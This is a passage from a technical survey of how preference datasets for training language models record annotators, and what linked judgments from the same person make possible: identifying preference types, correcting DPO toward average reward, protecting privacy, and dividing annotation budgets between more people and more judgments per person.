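| HH-RLHF | No | about 115 | mean 1,470, very uneven | 1 |
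| PRISM | Yes | 1,500 | mean 18, median 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | Yes | 3,603 | mean 65, median 67 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts, usually 1 for the rest |
| DICES-350 | Yes | 123 | 350 | 123 |
| DICES-990 | Yes | 173 | mean 417 | about 73 |

The means are totals divided by the number of people. In this table, a judgment in HH-RLHF is a choice between two responses, in PRISM a set of scores for two to four responses, in Community Alignment a choice among four responses, and in DICES a rating of one conversation.

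### Judgments without identifiers

The HH-RLHF release has no annotator information for individual comparisons, as *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) points out. Crowdworkers wrote their own messages to a language model. At each turn they picked the more helpful of two responses, or the more harmful one if their task was to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic found at one stage of collecting HH-RLHF that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 percent of the data. If that proportion held for the whole dataset, each of them made about 6,800 comparisons on average and everyone else about 360, so an average over the dataset would mostly reflect those 20 or so people. Without worker identifiers, an analyst can't reweight the data to count everyone equally.

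Only one person answered each question, so the data don't even give the population's mean answer to a particular question. The analyst can only average over many comparisons of one kind, such as those between a longer and a shorter response.

An analyst can sometimes link one person's judgments even if the dataset doesn't record who made them. A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and each continues from the response the worker chose in the previous one. If the data include the conversation so far, the analyst can match each comparison to the previous ones and link about four judgments. But these judgments all concern one conversation, so they may well be statistically dependent even given the person's type.

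### Identifiers without shared questions

PRISM records a participant ID with every score. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they did not share a fixed set. Some happened to ask the same question. For example, Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, which included seven religious and seven non-religious participants. But the interface picked the models at random, so two people with the same prompt would rarely have compared the same responses.

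The median of 19 judgments also overstates how much each person's answers reveal. Up to four models responded to the opening prompt of a conversation, but both responses in every later turn came from the model the participant had scored highest, so the later questions depend on the first answer. Participants compared different models only in the opening turns, about five per person. Scores for four responses give six pairwise comparisons, but these share responses and so have the same problem as pairs taken from one ranking.

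To find types in such data, the analyst needs a statistical model that applies across prompts. One option is to ignore the prompt and treat "model A or model B" as the question. Kirk and colleagues pool comparisons this way to rank the 21 models with a version of Rank Centrality. The 21 models form 210 pairs. If everyone completed six conversations and each opened with four models chosen at random, about 240 of the 1,500 people would have compared any given pair. Only about four would have compared three given pairs in three separate conversations. Oh and Shah's method can handle such gaps, but its estimates of the third moments would be very noisy.

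This approach also assumes that a type's preference between two models doesn't depend on the prompt. That may not hold, because in the PRISM rankings zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

People with different preferences may also ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more often about aliens, and one model is weak on that subject. Men would then score that model lower because of their topic rather than their taste. In PRISM, older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones. After controlling for the kind of conversation, 11 percent of the coefficients relating participants' characteristics to topics were significant at the 1 percent level. A preference type fitted to PRISM could therefore reflect what people ask about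 as well as which responses they prefer.

### How many people answered the same questions

Community Alignment has both annotator identifiers and shared prompts. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses, first for prompts that the researchers supplied and later for prompts they wrote themselves, so only the opening prompt of a conversation can be shared. Imai and colleagues count only 3,196 annotators, probably because they used the data before Zhang and colleagues added a second wave. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and the most active completed 249.

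At least ten people gave judgments on each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset has at least 25,820 shared judgments, or about seven per person. Since nobody completed more than 249 conversations, at least 76 people must have given three or more of these. The number is probably far higher, because annotators started with the supplied prompts.

But people who each answered three shared prompts may not have answered the same three. Suppose the annotators and prompts were split evenly among the five languages, with 720 people and 516 prompts in each, and everyone answered 26 of these prompts at random. Each prompt would have about 36 answers. On average, fewer than two people would have answered both prompts in a given pair, and for most sets of three, nobody would have answered all three. An analyst can use the identifiers to count the actual overlap, which could be much larger if the researchers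 gave many annotators the same list. If the overlap is this small, the analyst again has to group prompts, for example by the values that the responses express.

If enough people have each chosen among four responses to the same three prompts, their choices generically identify up to five types by Kruskal's theorem, compared with two for yes/no answers.

A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues is better suited to estimating moments. They showed each of 15,000 people 20 prompts drawn at random from 60, and every prompt had a fixed set of four responses. Any three prompts therefore have about 500 respondents in common, 100 in each country, except for a few prompts that they didn't use in every country. However, the paper's open dataset is Community Alignment, not this survey.

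Every rater in DICES-350 judged all 350 conversations, so the moment methods apply directly to any three conversations. The raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and an analyst can treat their answers as one block or combine them into a single verdict. With 350 conversations per person, clustering is also an option.

The main limitation is the small number of raters. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 for low-quality work, leaving 104. Even if an analyst knew each rater's type, the estimated share of a type that makes up half the population would have a standard error of about five percentage points. A type that makes up 5 percent of the population would have only about five members in the sample.

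Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast and raters who gave every conversation the same label. These exclusions could remove a preference type, because someone who gave every conversation the same label might be careless or might sincerely consider them all safe. The dataset's 43,050 rows include the excluded raters, so an analyst can check whether keeping them changes the estimated types.

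DICES-990 is larger, but each rater judged only some of its conversations. Aroyo and colleagues report 60 to 70 ratings per conversation, although their total of 72,104 rows works out at about 73. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, gives an average of 72. A set of three conversations has at least 13 raters in common on average, however the researchers divided the work, because an uneven division would only increase the overlap.

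Identifiers and shared questions are not enough if the options are too similar. If no response in a set expresses traditional values, for example, people who want one that does may answer just like everyone else. Zhang and colleagues measured how often sets of four responses to everyday prompts included one favouring traditional values, and how often they included one favouring "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security. When the responses were sampled independently, 15 percent of sets included a traditional response and 30 percent included a survival response, averaged across models. When they asked a model for four responses reflecting diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. They used such a request for Community Alignment, whereas the opening responses in PRISM were sampled independently.

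### Why identifiers are often missing

Standard reward-model training uses only the prompt, the two responses and the choice between them, so developers who collect data for that purpose have little reason to keep annotator IDs. Anthropic's researchers treated preference strength similarly. Their interface recorded how strongly workers preferred a response, but they discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

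When several people label the same item, researchers commonly keep only the majority vote, as Kirk and colleagues note. This discards the links between each person's judgments and also the population mean, since a 60/40 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label. In DICES-350, the raters' majority verdict differed from an expert's in 34 percent of conversations, and in most of these the expert considered the conversation unsafe. Majority labels would not show how many raters agreed with the expert. Publishing the vote counts would restore the means, but not the covariances between questions. Majority voting can't explain why HH-RLHF lacks annotator identifiers, because each comparison had only one annotator.

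Privacy is another reason to leave out information about annotators. Anthropic surveyed its workers' demographics anonymously, which protected the workers but meant that nobody could connect their answers to their judgments.

Contracts with annotation firms could also restrict what a developer publishes. But Zhang and colleagues recruited their annotators through a data-labelling company and released judgments that users can group by annotator.

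### What a pseudonym preserves and risks

A pseudonymous identifier replaces a person's name with an arbitrary code. The code shows when two answers came from the same person, which is all the moment methods need. It also lets anyone with the data combine everything the person revealed. In PRISM, that can include views on abortion, religion and immigration, as well as details of workplace disputes and intimate relationships. The code also links these answers to a survey with the participant's age, ethnicity and religion, and their own description of their values.

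Kirk and colleagues told participants that they would publish the data, gave them 14 days to withdraw, and prohibited users of the data from trying to identify anyone. They also ran software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 texts by participants, but the researchers read them and found no personal information. Such software would not detect ordinary details that together identify one person, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a risk of re-identification remains.

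A rater's answers can identify them. Ten independent, evenly split yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Among 104 raters, a given person's combination would be unique about 90 percent of the time. Anyone who knew how a rater had judged those ten conversations could probably find that rater's row, and with it their other 340 judgments and demographic details. Real ratings are less evenly split and depend on each other, so identifying someone would usually take more than ten judgments.

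Kirk and colleagues support publishing identifiers to show whose preferences a dataset contains and to make personalization possible. They also recommend making individual disagreements visible before anyone decides how to aggregate them. Aroyo and colleagues support publishing identifiers so that others can compare ways of combining ratings, including across demographic groups. They add that researchers can draw small samples from the data to see how much results vary with the three to five raters that most projects use.

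Liu and colleagues warn, however, that a model trained on preference data may leak private information even if the raw data stay secret. They describe early work on differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, but note that this protection can noticeably increase estimation error.

Finding types requires much less information than PRISM publishes. A publisher could omit demographics and free text, and give each person a new code after every five judgments on shared questions. Five yes/no answers per code are still generically enough to identify up to four types, and no code would lead to a person's full record. The data would be less useful for purposes that need long records, such as personalization and assigning individuals to types.

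For a short questionnaire that everyone completes, the publisher could release only the number of people who gave each combination of answers. Five yes/no questions have 32 combinations, and the moment methods use only their frequencies. A combination that only one person gave could still expose that person, so the publisher might have to merge rare combinations or add noise. Conversations are harder to protect because someone could link groups of judgments with different codes by the person's writing style or recurring subjects.

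## What linked judgments add when language models are trained on preferences

A reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses that people prefer, and developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices. Both methods normally assume that a single reward function describes everyone, so they ignore who made each judgment.

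### The average reward

When people with different preferences share one language model, its developer must decide how to combine those preferences. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) aim for the average reward, Σ_a q_a R_a(y), where q_a is type a's share of the population and R_a(y) is the reward that type a assigns to response y. A type's choices depend only on differences between its rewards, so they determine those rewards only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards ranks the responses the same way whatever these constants are. This rules out maximizing the reward of the worst-off type, for example. They add that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight than their share.

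Anonymous choices do not determine this average. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90 percent of people slightly prefer the second of two responses, with a reward difference of 0.5, while the other 10 percent find it offensive and prefer the first by 10.5. The second response has the lower average reward, by 0.6, yet people choose it 56 percent of the time. They would choose it just as often if everyone preferred it by 0.24. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous data in every population. This is compatible with the finding that two Bradley–Terry types over five items are generically identifiable, because a generic result allows exceptions.

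Linked judgments distinguish the two populations in the example, since the persistent disagreement is 0.14 in the first and zero in the second. If enough judgments per person identify the types, the average reward gap on question k follows directly:

Σ_a q_a log((1 + P_ka)/(1 − P_ka)).

But it may still be hard to estimate. In the example, the second response has the lower average reward only if the offended minority chooses it less than 1.1 percent of the time. Confirming that the rate is that low takes many answers from a small group.

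DPO ranks responses by something else. With enough data, it orders them by Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative. Shirali and colleagues show how this can favour a mediocre option. Suppose three equally common types assign these rewards to summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
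| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but people choose it over each of the others 50.3 percent of the time, so DPO ranks it first. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each alternative appears could change the ranking for 20 percent of 1,519 Pew survey questions. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) also point out that standard training may not satisfy users even on average.

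### A correction from two linked judgments

Let g_a be the amount by which type a prefers the second response, and let ḡ and V be the mean and variance of g_a across the population. People choose the second response with probability Σ_a q_a σ(g_a), where σ is the logistic function. DPO in effect replaces this with σ(ḡ). Shirali and colleagues add the next nonzero term of the Taylor expansion:

Σ_a q_a σ(g_a) ≈ σ(ḡ) + ½σ''(ḡ)V.

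They call the resulting method first-order corrected DPO. It trains the language model so that

σ(h) + (α/2)σ''(h)V

matches people's choices, where

h = λ log(π(y_2)/π_0(y_2)) − λ log(π(y_1)/π_0(y_1)).

Here π(y) and π_0(y) are the probabilities that the trained and original models produce response y, and λ controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the theory suggests α = 1.

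Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimizes an average loss, can consistently estimate V from anonymous data. Two linked judgments are enough for an approximation. Let J_1 be the probability that one person would choose the second response on both of two occasions, and J_2 the probability that they would choose the second and then the first. Then

V ≈ (J_1 − (J_1 + J_2)²)/σ'(ḡ)².

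The numerator is a quarter of τ, the persistent disagreement. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict joint answers to pairs of different questions, then apply it to the same question paired with itself, so nobody has to answer a question twice. The estimate therefore depends on how accurately the model predicts a case that may be missing from its training data.

In the summaries example, the three gaps for medium against short are 1, −3 and 1, so ḡ is −0.33 and V is 3.56. The uncorrected formula predicts that people choose the medium summary 41.7 percent of the time. The correction with this V raises the prediction to 48.9 percent, close to the true 50.3. But the formula for V gives only 1.76, because the logistic function flattens out at large gaps, and with that value the corrected prediction is 45.3 percent.

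The correction also struggles to overturn a narrow majority. If V comes from the formula, with h in place of ḡ, the predicted probability for small h is about

½ + (1 − ατ)h/4.

For medium against short, τ is 0.415. With α = 1, the fit closest to the original model still ranks the medium summary first. The order reverses only if α exceeds 1/0.415, or about 2.4. An α this large would also reverse other narrow majorities with a similar τ, including those that agree with the average reward.

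Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. Each of three types preferred a different position relative to the prompt. Ordinary DPO favoured the middle position, although the two outer ones had the highest average reward. The corrected version favoured the outer positions even with α = 1, and more strongly with larger values of α.

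Other kinds of data can also avoid the impossibility result. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a consistent estimator of the population's average preference vector from choices and response times, assuming linear rewards and a standard model of decision times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) estimates average utility from repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task, without assuming that people fall into types.

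### Labels from every type

The average reward is easier to learn if one person of each type answers every question. Suppose there are r equally common Bradley–Terry types. The probability that all of them choose the second response, divided by the probability that all choose the first, is

Π_a exp(g_a) = exp(rḡ).

Unanimous answers therefore follow a logistic model with reward gap rḡ. Shirali and colleagues use a loss of −log σ(rh) if everyone chooses the second response, −log σ(−rh) if everyone chooses the first, and zero otherwise. With enough data, minimizing this loss gives the language model that is optimal for the average reward.

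The method wastes a lot of data. When the choice is between a medium and a short summary, the three types agree on only 9.4 percent of questions. They choose the short summary in 73 percent of those cases, which correctly reverses DPO's order, but the loss excludes the other 90.6 percent of questions.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities π and π_0 must discard every question on which the types disagree. Developers can use all the answers if they train a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards and use the average to relabel the data for DPO. This requires training and storing several models.

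To test the loss on a language model, Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. They replaced the original choices with those of three simulated types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. The table shows how often the trained models ranked test responses in the same order as the average reward:

| Training labels | Reward model | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
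| One random type per comparison | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Agreement among all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

These gains come from having labels from all types, so they are not evidence for the correction based on pairs of linked judgments. The comparison also doesn't count the judgments discarded when the types disagreed. For each pair of responses, the researchers kept drawing new answers from the three types until all three agreed. If the types were indifferent between the two responses, they would agree a quarter of the time, and each label would take 12 judgments on average.

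To collect such labels, a developer must also know each annotator's type, which Shirali and colleagues suggest inferring from questionnaires. Linked judgments could serve the same purpose, although inferring types from a few noisy answers would misclassify some annotators.

### EM-DPO and three-way choices

Chidambaram and colleagues learn the types and train the language models together. Their method, EM-DPO, uses DPO for the M-step of expectation-maximization, training one copy of the language model for each type. A second algorithm combines the copies into one model for everyone, aiming to minimize the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it loses compared with having its own model.

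They tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from different countries. They simulated 1,500 people from four countries, each making 32 yes/no choices. These are the accuracies in predicting choices, in percent:

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO with known countries | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
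| Clustering, then DPO | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| One DPO model | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

On average, EM-DPO was only half a percentage point more accurate than a single DPO model, and knowing the countries added just another half point. This dataset therefore leaves little room for learning types to help. EM-DPO had larger reward margins than the models trained with known countries, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a sign of structure within countries. Accuracy did not improve in the same way, so the larger margins may only mean that the models were more confident. The combined model's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

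The other dataset, MPI, consists of choices between phrases that describe personality. The earlier simulation with two opposed personalities and one choice per person also used it. Replacing two-way choices with three-way ones raised accuracy for the opposed personalities from 51.5 and 55.0 percent to 58.4 percent for both, still far below the accuracy of models trained with known personalities. Accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1 to 63.4 percent.

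The theoretical case for three-way choices rests on a theorem by Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. Suppose a person's reward for an option is β·ψ, where ψ lists the option's features and the preference vector β varies across the population in any way. Choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of β if:

- its moments do not grow too quickly
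- the features of each option can vary freely in some region around zero
- people's preferences are unrelated to the options they see.

The feature values only need to vary locally, whereas related proofs required some features to take extremely large values.

A third option helps because of the shape of the logit formula. As an option's attractiveness changes, the curvature of its choice probability p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). With two equally attractive options, p is 1/2 and the curvature is zero, so small opposite preferences cancel in the average. With three, p is 1/3 and the curvature is 2/27, so small opposite preferences shift the average choice probability.

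### Are three-way choices necessary?

Chidambaram and colleagues refer to "the necessity of ternary preferences" in their paper's title, and their abstract describes binary comparisons as insufficient when each user provides finite data. Their proof covers a narrower case, in which the population is split equally between β and −β and each person gives one yes/no answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) repeats the conclusion that rankings of three or more responses are "necessary for identification" without mentioning this restriction.

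A second linked answer defeats the counterexample. Someone with preference vector β has a mean answer of tanh(β·a/2) to a question with feature difference a. If the same person answers another question with feature difference b, the average product in the split population is

E[x_1 x_2] = tanh(β·a/2) · tanh(β·b/2),

because the two minus signs cancel for people with −β. If everyone is indifferent, the average product is zero. The two populations therefore differ whenever β affects both answers.

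Linked answers can also reduce the number of people needed. If readers are evenly split between brevity and detail, as in the first summaries example, their answers to "A or B" and "A or C" have an average product of 1/5. With about 225 people answering both questions, that average is three standard errors from zero. With one three-way choice per person, the analyst has to distinguish a 28.6 percent share for the medium summary from 33.3 percent, which takes about 880 people to reach the same threshold.

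In fact, two linked yes/no answers can determine the whole distribution of β under the same conditions on moments, features and independence, provided the answers are also independent given β. The expansion

tanh(t/2) = t/2 − t³/24 + …

has only odd powers of t. Single answers to questions with small feature differences therefore reveal the averages of β·a, (β·a)³ and so on, but none of the even powers. The product of two linked answers supplies those, because an odd power times an odd power is an even power. Together, the answers give every moment of β in every direction, and these moments determine its distribution.

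This is consistent with the earlier result that two judgments leave a rotation undetermined, because that result allowed each question to have any answer probabilities, whereas here the linear reward formula connects the answers to all questions. If that formula is wrong, the argument fails. High moments are also very hard to estimate, so a developer can learn little from this result about how large a sample they would need.

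Chidambaram and colleagues consider asking each person many binary questions, but regard it as impractical because the number of questions must grow with the number of features. Their calculation finds the person's feature weights β by solving the equations β·d = log(p/(1 − p)), where d is the feature difference and p is the person's probability of choosing the first option. Because a single answer to a question does not reveal p, even that many answers would not reveal β exactly.

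This requirement applies when solving for each person separately. With a finite number of types, everyone of the same type provides information about the same β, so more people can make up for short questionnaires. Five linked answers are generically enough to identify four types with unrestricted profiles, however many features describe the responses. Chidambaram and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA experiment pools people in this way, training a seven-billion-parameter model on 32 binary answers per person. A direct test of their claim would collect two or three linked binary answers from each simulated person in MPI and compare the results with those from three-way choices.

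### Longer rankings

Longer rankings collect more information in each answer. Li, Wang and colleagues state a limit for Plackett–Luce types under which telling four types apart requires rankings of at least eight responses, and sorting eight responses can take 16 pairwise comparisons. Comparing this with five linked judgments is not quite fair, because the limit means only that some sets of four types can't be told apart from shorter rankings, and the five-judgment result allows for such exceptions.

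Li and colleagues' method, MoPLEx, lengthens each ranking by adding responses generated by the base language model. They prove that r types are identifiable from the longer rankings if there are at least r extra responses with distinct scores. However, the proof relies on the population's distribution of rankings of the expanded set, including rankings that place generated responses above original ones. In practice, nobody judges the generated responses, and the method ranks them last for everyone. Two populations that produce the same original rankings will therefore also produce the same lengthened rankings, so the extra responses add an assumption about people's preferences but no evidence.

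The assumption that generated responses are worse than existing ones can still help in practice. On UltraFeedback, where the four "types" are criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, MoPLEx ranked responses with 75.0 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70.7 percent without the generated responses and to 65.5 percent with only one type. Li and colleagues also checked the assumption with reward models trained on each criterion. These models scored over 81 percent of the generated responses below the existing ones.

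MoPLEx's result on PERSONA is harder to interpret. It assigned single pairwise comparisons to one of 12 demographic profiles with 57.1 percent accuracy. Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so if the profiles are equally common and see the same questions, no method can assign more than a sixth of the comparisons correctly, apart from chance variation. The competing methods reached 18 to 20 percent, close to this limit. MoPLEx probably also benefited from differences between the prompts or responses shown to each profile. Linking each profile's comparisons would have provided much more evidence about preferences.

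### Adapting to a new person

Personalized reward models are built to predict what one person will prefer, so they don't need to recover types or shares. Many express each person's reward as a combination of a few shared base rewards. Once the model has learned these from other people, it only has to estimate how much weight a new person gives to each. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) follows this approach and infers a person's reward from a reference set of their own comparisons.

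The number of comparisons varies widely. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 100 or 150 comparisons of Reddit summaries from each person in the training data and 50 from each new person. On PRISM, where people have fewer conversations, it uses all the available data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to adapt from only 4, 8 or 16 answers, which a transformer reads as examples without any retraining. They tested this on 42 people's choices between pairs of snacks, holding out a small group whose preferences the model had not seen:

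| Answers from the new group | Accuracy, choices only | Accuracy, choices and response times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Sun and colleagues argue that adapting to unfamiliar preferences is "fundamentally impossible" from binary choices alone, but the limit they prove comes from the simplified network they study, a transformer with a single linear-attention layer. That network can use the answers only through a linear function of the average product of the answers and the feature differences. With unlimited answers to sufficiently varied questions, this average determines the person's preference vector, but recovering the vector requires a nonlinear calculation that the network cannot do and ordinary logistic regression can.

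Some personalization methods need no judgments from the new person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks responses using only a profile of the user's content. On a recommendation benchmark, it matched the strongest factorized reward model, but another method that used each person's comparisons scored slightly higher. The benchmark measures how closely the chosen text matches a reference text, so the result does not show that a profile can replace judgments for predicting preferences.

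Adapting from a few answers also depends on longer records from other people. The participants in Sun and colleagues' snack data made 60 to 200 choices each, and the model had to learn from most of them before 16 answers from a new group could be useful.

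## Dividing a budget between more people and more judgments per person

With a fixed budget, a researcher can collect one judgment from each of many people or several from each of fewer people. One judgment per person is the most efficient way to estimate the population's average answer, unless recruiting people is expensive. But recovering preference types requires at least three judgments from each person, and collecting more is often worthwhile.

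### Estimating a population mean

Suppose N people each answer a question m times, which gives B = Nm judgments. People's mean answers differ from each other with variance τ, the persistent disagreement, and a single answer varies around the person's own mean with average variance v. Averaging m answers from the same person divides v by m but leaves τ unchanged. The error variance of the estimated population mean is therefore

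(τ + v/m)/N = (mτ + v)/B.

For a given B, the standard error is smallest when m = 1. With τ = 0.1 and v = 0.9, it is 0.032 for a thousand people answering once and 0.044 for a hundred people answering ten times.

Few researchers would ask a person the same question ten times, but the formula also covers averages over many questions, such as how often people choose the longer response. For these averages, each judgment must use a new random question, and τ is the variance between people's own averages.

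Recruiting costs change the answer. If it costs c_p to recruit and instruct a person and c_j to collect a judgment, a budget C pays for C/(c_p + m·c_j) people, and the variance becomes

(c_p + m·c_j)(τ + v/m)/C.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term that grows with m, m·c_j·τ, and one that shrinks, c_p·v/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

m = √(c_p·v/(c_j·τ)).

If recruiting a person costs as much as 20 judgments, and τ and v are again 0.1 and 0.9, the best number of judgments per person is √180, or about 13. Any number from 8 to 25 raises the variance by less than 10 percent, but one judgment per person makes it nearly four times as large. The best number is lower when people differ more, falling to 4 or 5 when τ = v = 0.5.

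*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preference data for reward models, estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. At those prices, a cost ratio of 20 means that recruiting and instructing each person costs $2 to $14.

The formula for m does not include the budget, so a researcher with more money should recruit more people rather than lengthen the questionnaire. *How to distribute data across tasks for meta-learning?* (2021) reports a similar pattern for models that learn from many small tasks. In linear regression and image classification, the best number of data points per task stayed constant once the budget was large.

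Ignoring who gave each judgment can make a study too small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recommends about 2.63/δ² judgments to detect a preference between two systems, where δ is the difference between the win rate and one half. For a win rate of 55 percent, that is about 1,050 judgments. The formula has no term for the number of judgments per rater. If each rater gives 13 judgments, with the same τ and v as before, the variance is 2.2 times as large as with independent judgments, and the study needs about 2,300 judgments.

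Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reach a similar conclusion for personalized reward models. They bound the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its expected loss in the population. The main term is proportional to

√((W/m + T)/N),

where W is the average variance of the loss within a rater and T is the variance between raters' average losses. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is smallest with one judgment per rater. But a personalized model also has to learn each person's preferences. To apply the bound to new people, Barreto and colleagues assume that every rater supplies an additional set of answers for this purpose, and the single judgment does not include those.

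### Recovering types

A person who gives m judgments contributes m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 triples to the third moment, so doubling a questionnaire from 10 to 20 questions raises the number of triples per person from 120 to 1,140. These triples are not independent, because they share answers and all come from one person, who has a single type.

To see how much the extra triples help, suppose two equally common types have opposite mean answers that don't vary across questions, and the analyst estimates the third moment by averaging all the triples. The last two columns show the total number of judgments needed for a given standard error, as a percentage of the number needed with three judgments per person.

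| Judgments per person | Triples per 1,000 judgments | Judgments needed, means of ±0.6 | Judgments needed, means of ±0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 333 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 59% | 26% |
| 10 | 12,000 | 51% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 57,000 | 61% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 392,000 | 104% | 4.4% |

With means of ±0.6, the best number of judgments per person is nine. A majority vote over ten answers gets a person's type wrong only 2 percent of the time, so further answers from the same person add little and the money would be better spent on someone new. With means of ±0.3, the majority vote is still wrong 17 percent of the time after ten answers, and more judgments per person keep helping up to about 47.

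Recruiting costs favour longer questionnaires here too. If recruiting someone costs as much as 20 judgments, the best number of judgments per person for means of ±0.6 rises from nine to about 22. But as with DICES-350, the number of people limits how precisely the analyst can estimate the types' shares. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project used fewer than 20 trained annotators over about nine months. If a type makes up half the population, the standard error of its estimated share is at least 11 percentage points with so few people, however many judgments each person gives. Oh and Shah's bound on the number of people also has a term that does not depend on the number of judgments per person.

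Fatigue makes long questionnaires less useful for finding types than for estimating a mean. Suppose tired people answer half the questions at random. The mean of a late answer is then halved, and the mean of a product of three late answers falls to an eighth of what it would have been. The product is about as noisy as before, so measuring the third moment with the same relative accuracy takes roughly 64 times as many independent triples. The types also appear closer together than they are. If the questions come in random order, the analyst can compare the covariances among early answers with those among late answers and drop the late answers if their covariances are much smaller.

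### The number of different questions

The researcher must also choose how many different questions to use. Suppose 2,000 people each answer ten questions drawn at random. If the pool contains 20 questions, about 210 people answer any given set of three. With 100 questions, only one or two do, and with 1,000, nobody answers most sets of three. The analyst can combine information from many sets, because the number of unknown mean answers grows only in proportion to the size of the pool. But each question also needs enough answers, and in a pool of 1,000 it would get only about 20.

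One compromise is to give everyone the same few core questions and draw the rest from a larger pool. Once the core questions (five for up to four types) have identified the types, the second moments between the core answers and the answers to a pool question give each type's mean answer to that question. If 2,000 people each answer five pool questions from a pool of 50, every pool question gets 200 answers, about 100 of them from a type that makes up half the population. Even if the analyst knew everyone's type, the standard error of that type's mean answer could be as high as 0.1. With a pool of 500, it could be as high as 0.32.

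### Split designs

Not everyone has to give several judgments. In a split design, most people give a single anonymous judgment, which is enough to estimate the population means, and a smaller group gives several linked judgments, which identify the types. The three-sample method of Rabani and colleagues, in which only one group answers 2r − 1 times, is also a split design.

A split design is useful for tracking shares over time or across countries, as long as the types stay the same. In population I, about 190 anonymous answers can be enough once the analyst knows the profiles. But more anonymous answers cannot correct an error in those profiles. If the estimate from the linked group for type 1's mean answer to question 1 were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the estimated share of type 1 would approach 65 percent instead of 60.

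Estimating persistent disagreement requires a different division. With n_R repeated pairs and n_B anonymous answers, the variance of the estimate of τ is approximately

(1 − (μ² + τ)²)/n_R + 4μ²(1 − μ²)/n_B.

If μ = 0.4, τ = 0.2 and every judgment costs the same, the best division is about 1.1 anonymous answers for each pair, so 64 percent of the judgments should be repeats. If opinion is evenly split, the second term is zero and nearly all the judgments should be repeats. Saravanan and colleagues' worst-case guarantee leads instead to a division of four anonymous answers per pair. They propose using repeats as a small calibration subset, which makes sense if a developer is already collecting the anonymous judgments for another purpose, such as training a reward model.

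Theory for a related problem suggests that the linked group can be small. *Meta-learning for mixed linear regression* (Kong, Somani and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks that each follow one of r linear functions, much as each person belongs to one of r types. It shows that many tasks with little data are enough if there are also about r^1.5 medium-sized tasks with about √r examples each, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 16 types, that would be 64 tasks with four examples each, if the unspecified constants were one. A follow-up, *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches* (Kong, Somani and colleagues, 2020), reduces the number of examples per medium-sized task to the order of log r and tolerates some outliers. Both results concern numerical outcomes of a linear function, so the sample sizes do not carry over directly to pairwise choices.

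### Experiments that vary raters per item

Most experiments on annotation budgets vary how many raters judge each item, not how many judgments each rater gives. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparing two AI models against human labels. One model drew its labels from the same distribution as the humans, while the other mixed in noise. The simulations used distributions fitted to real datasets, with total budgets of 100 to 50,000 judgments and 1 to 500 raters per item. They assumed that new people rated each item.

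The table shows the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant difference with 30 percent noise, and the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Accuracy compares only the majority labels, while total variation compares the full distributions of labels.

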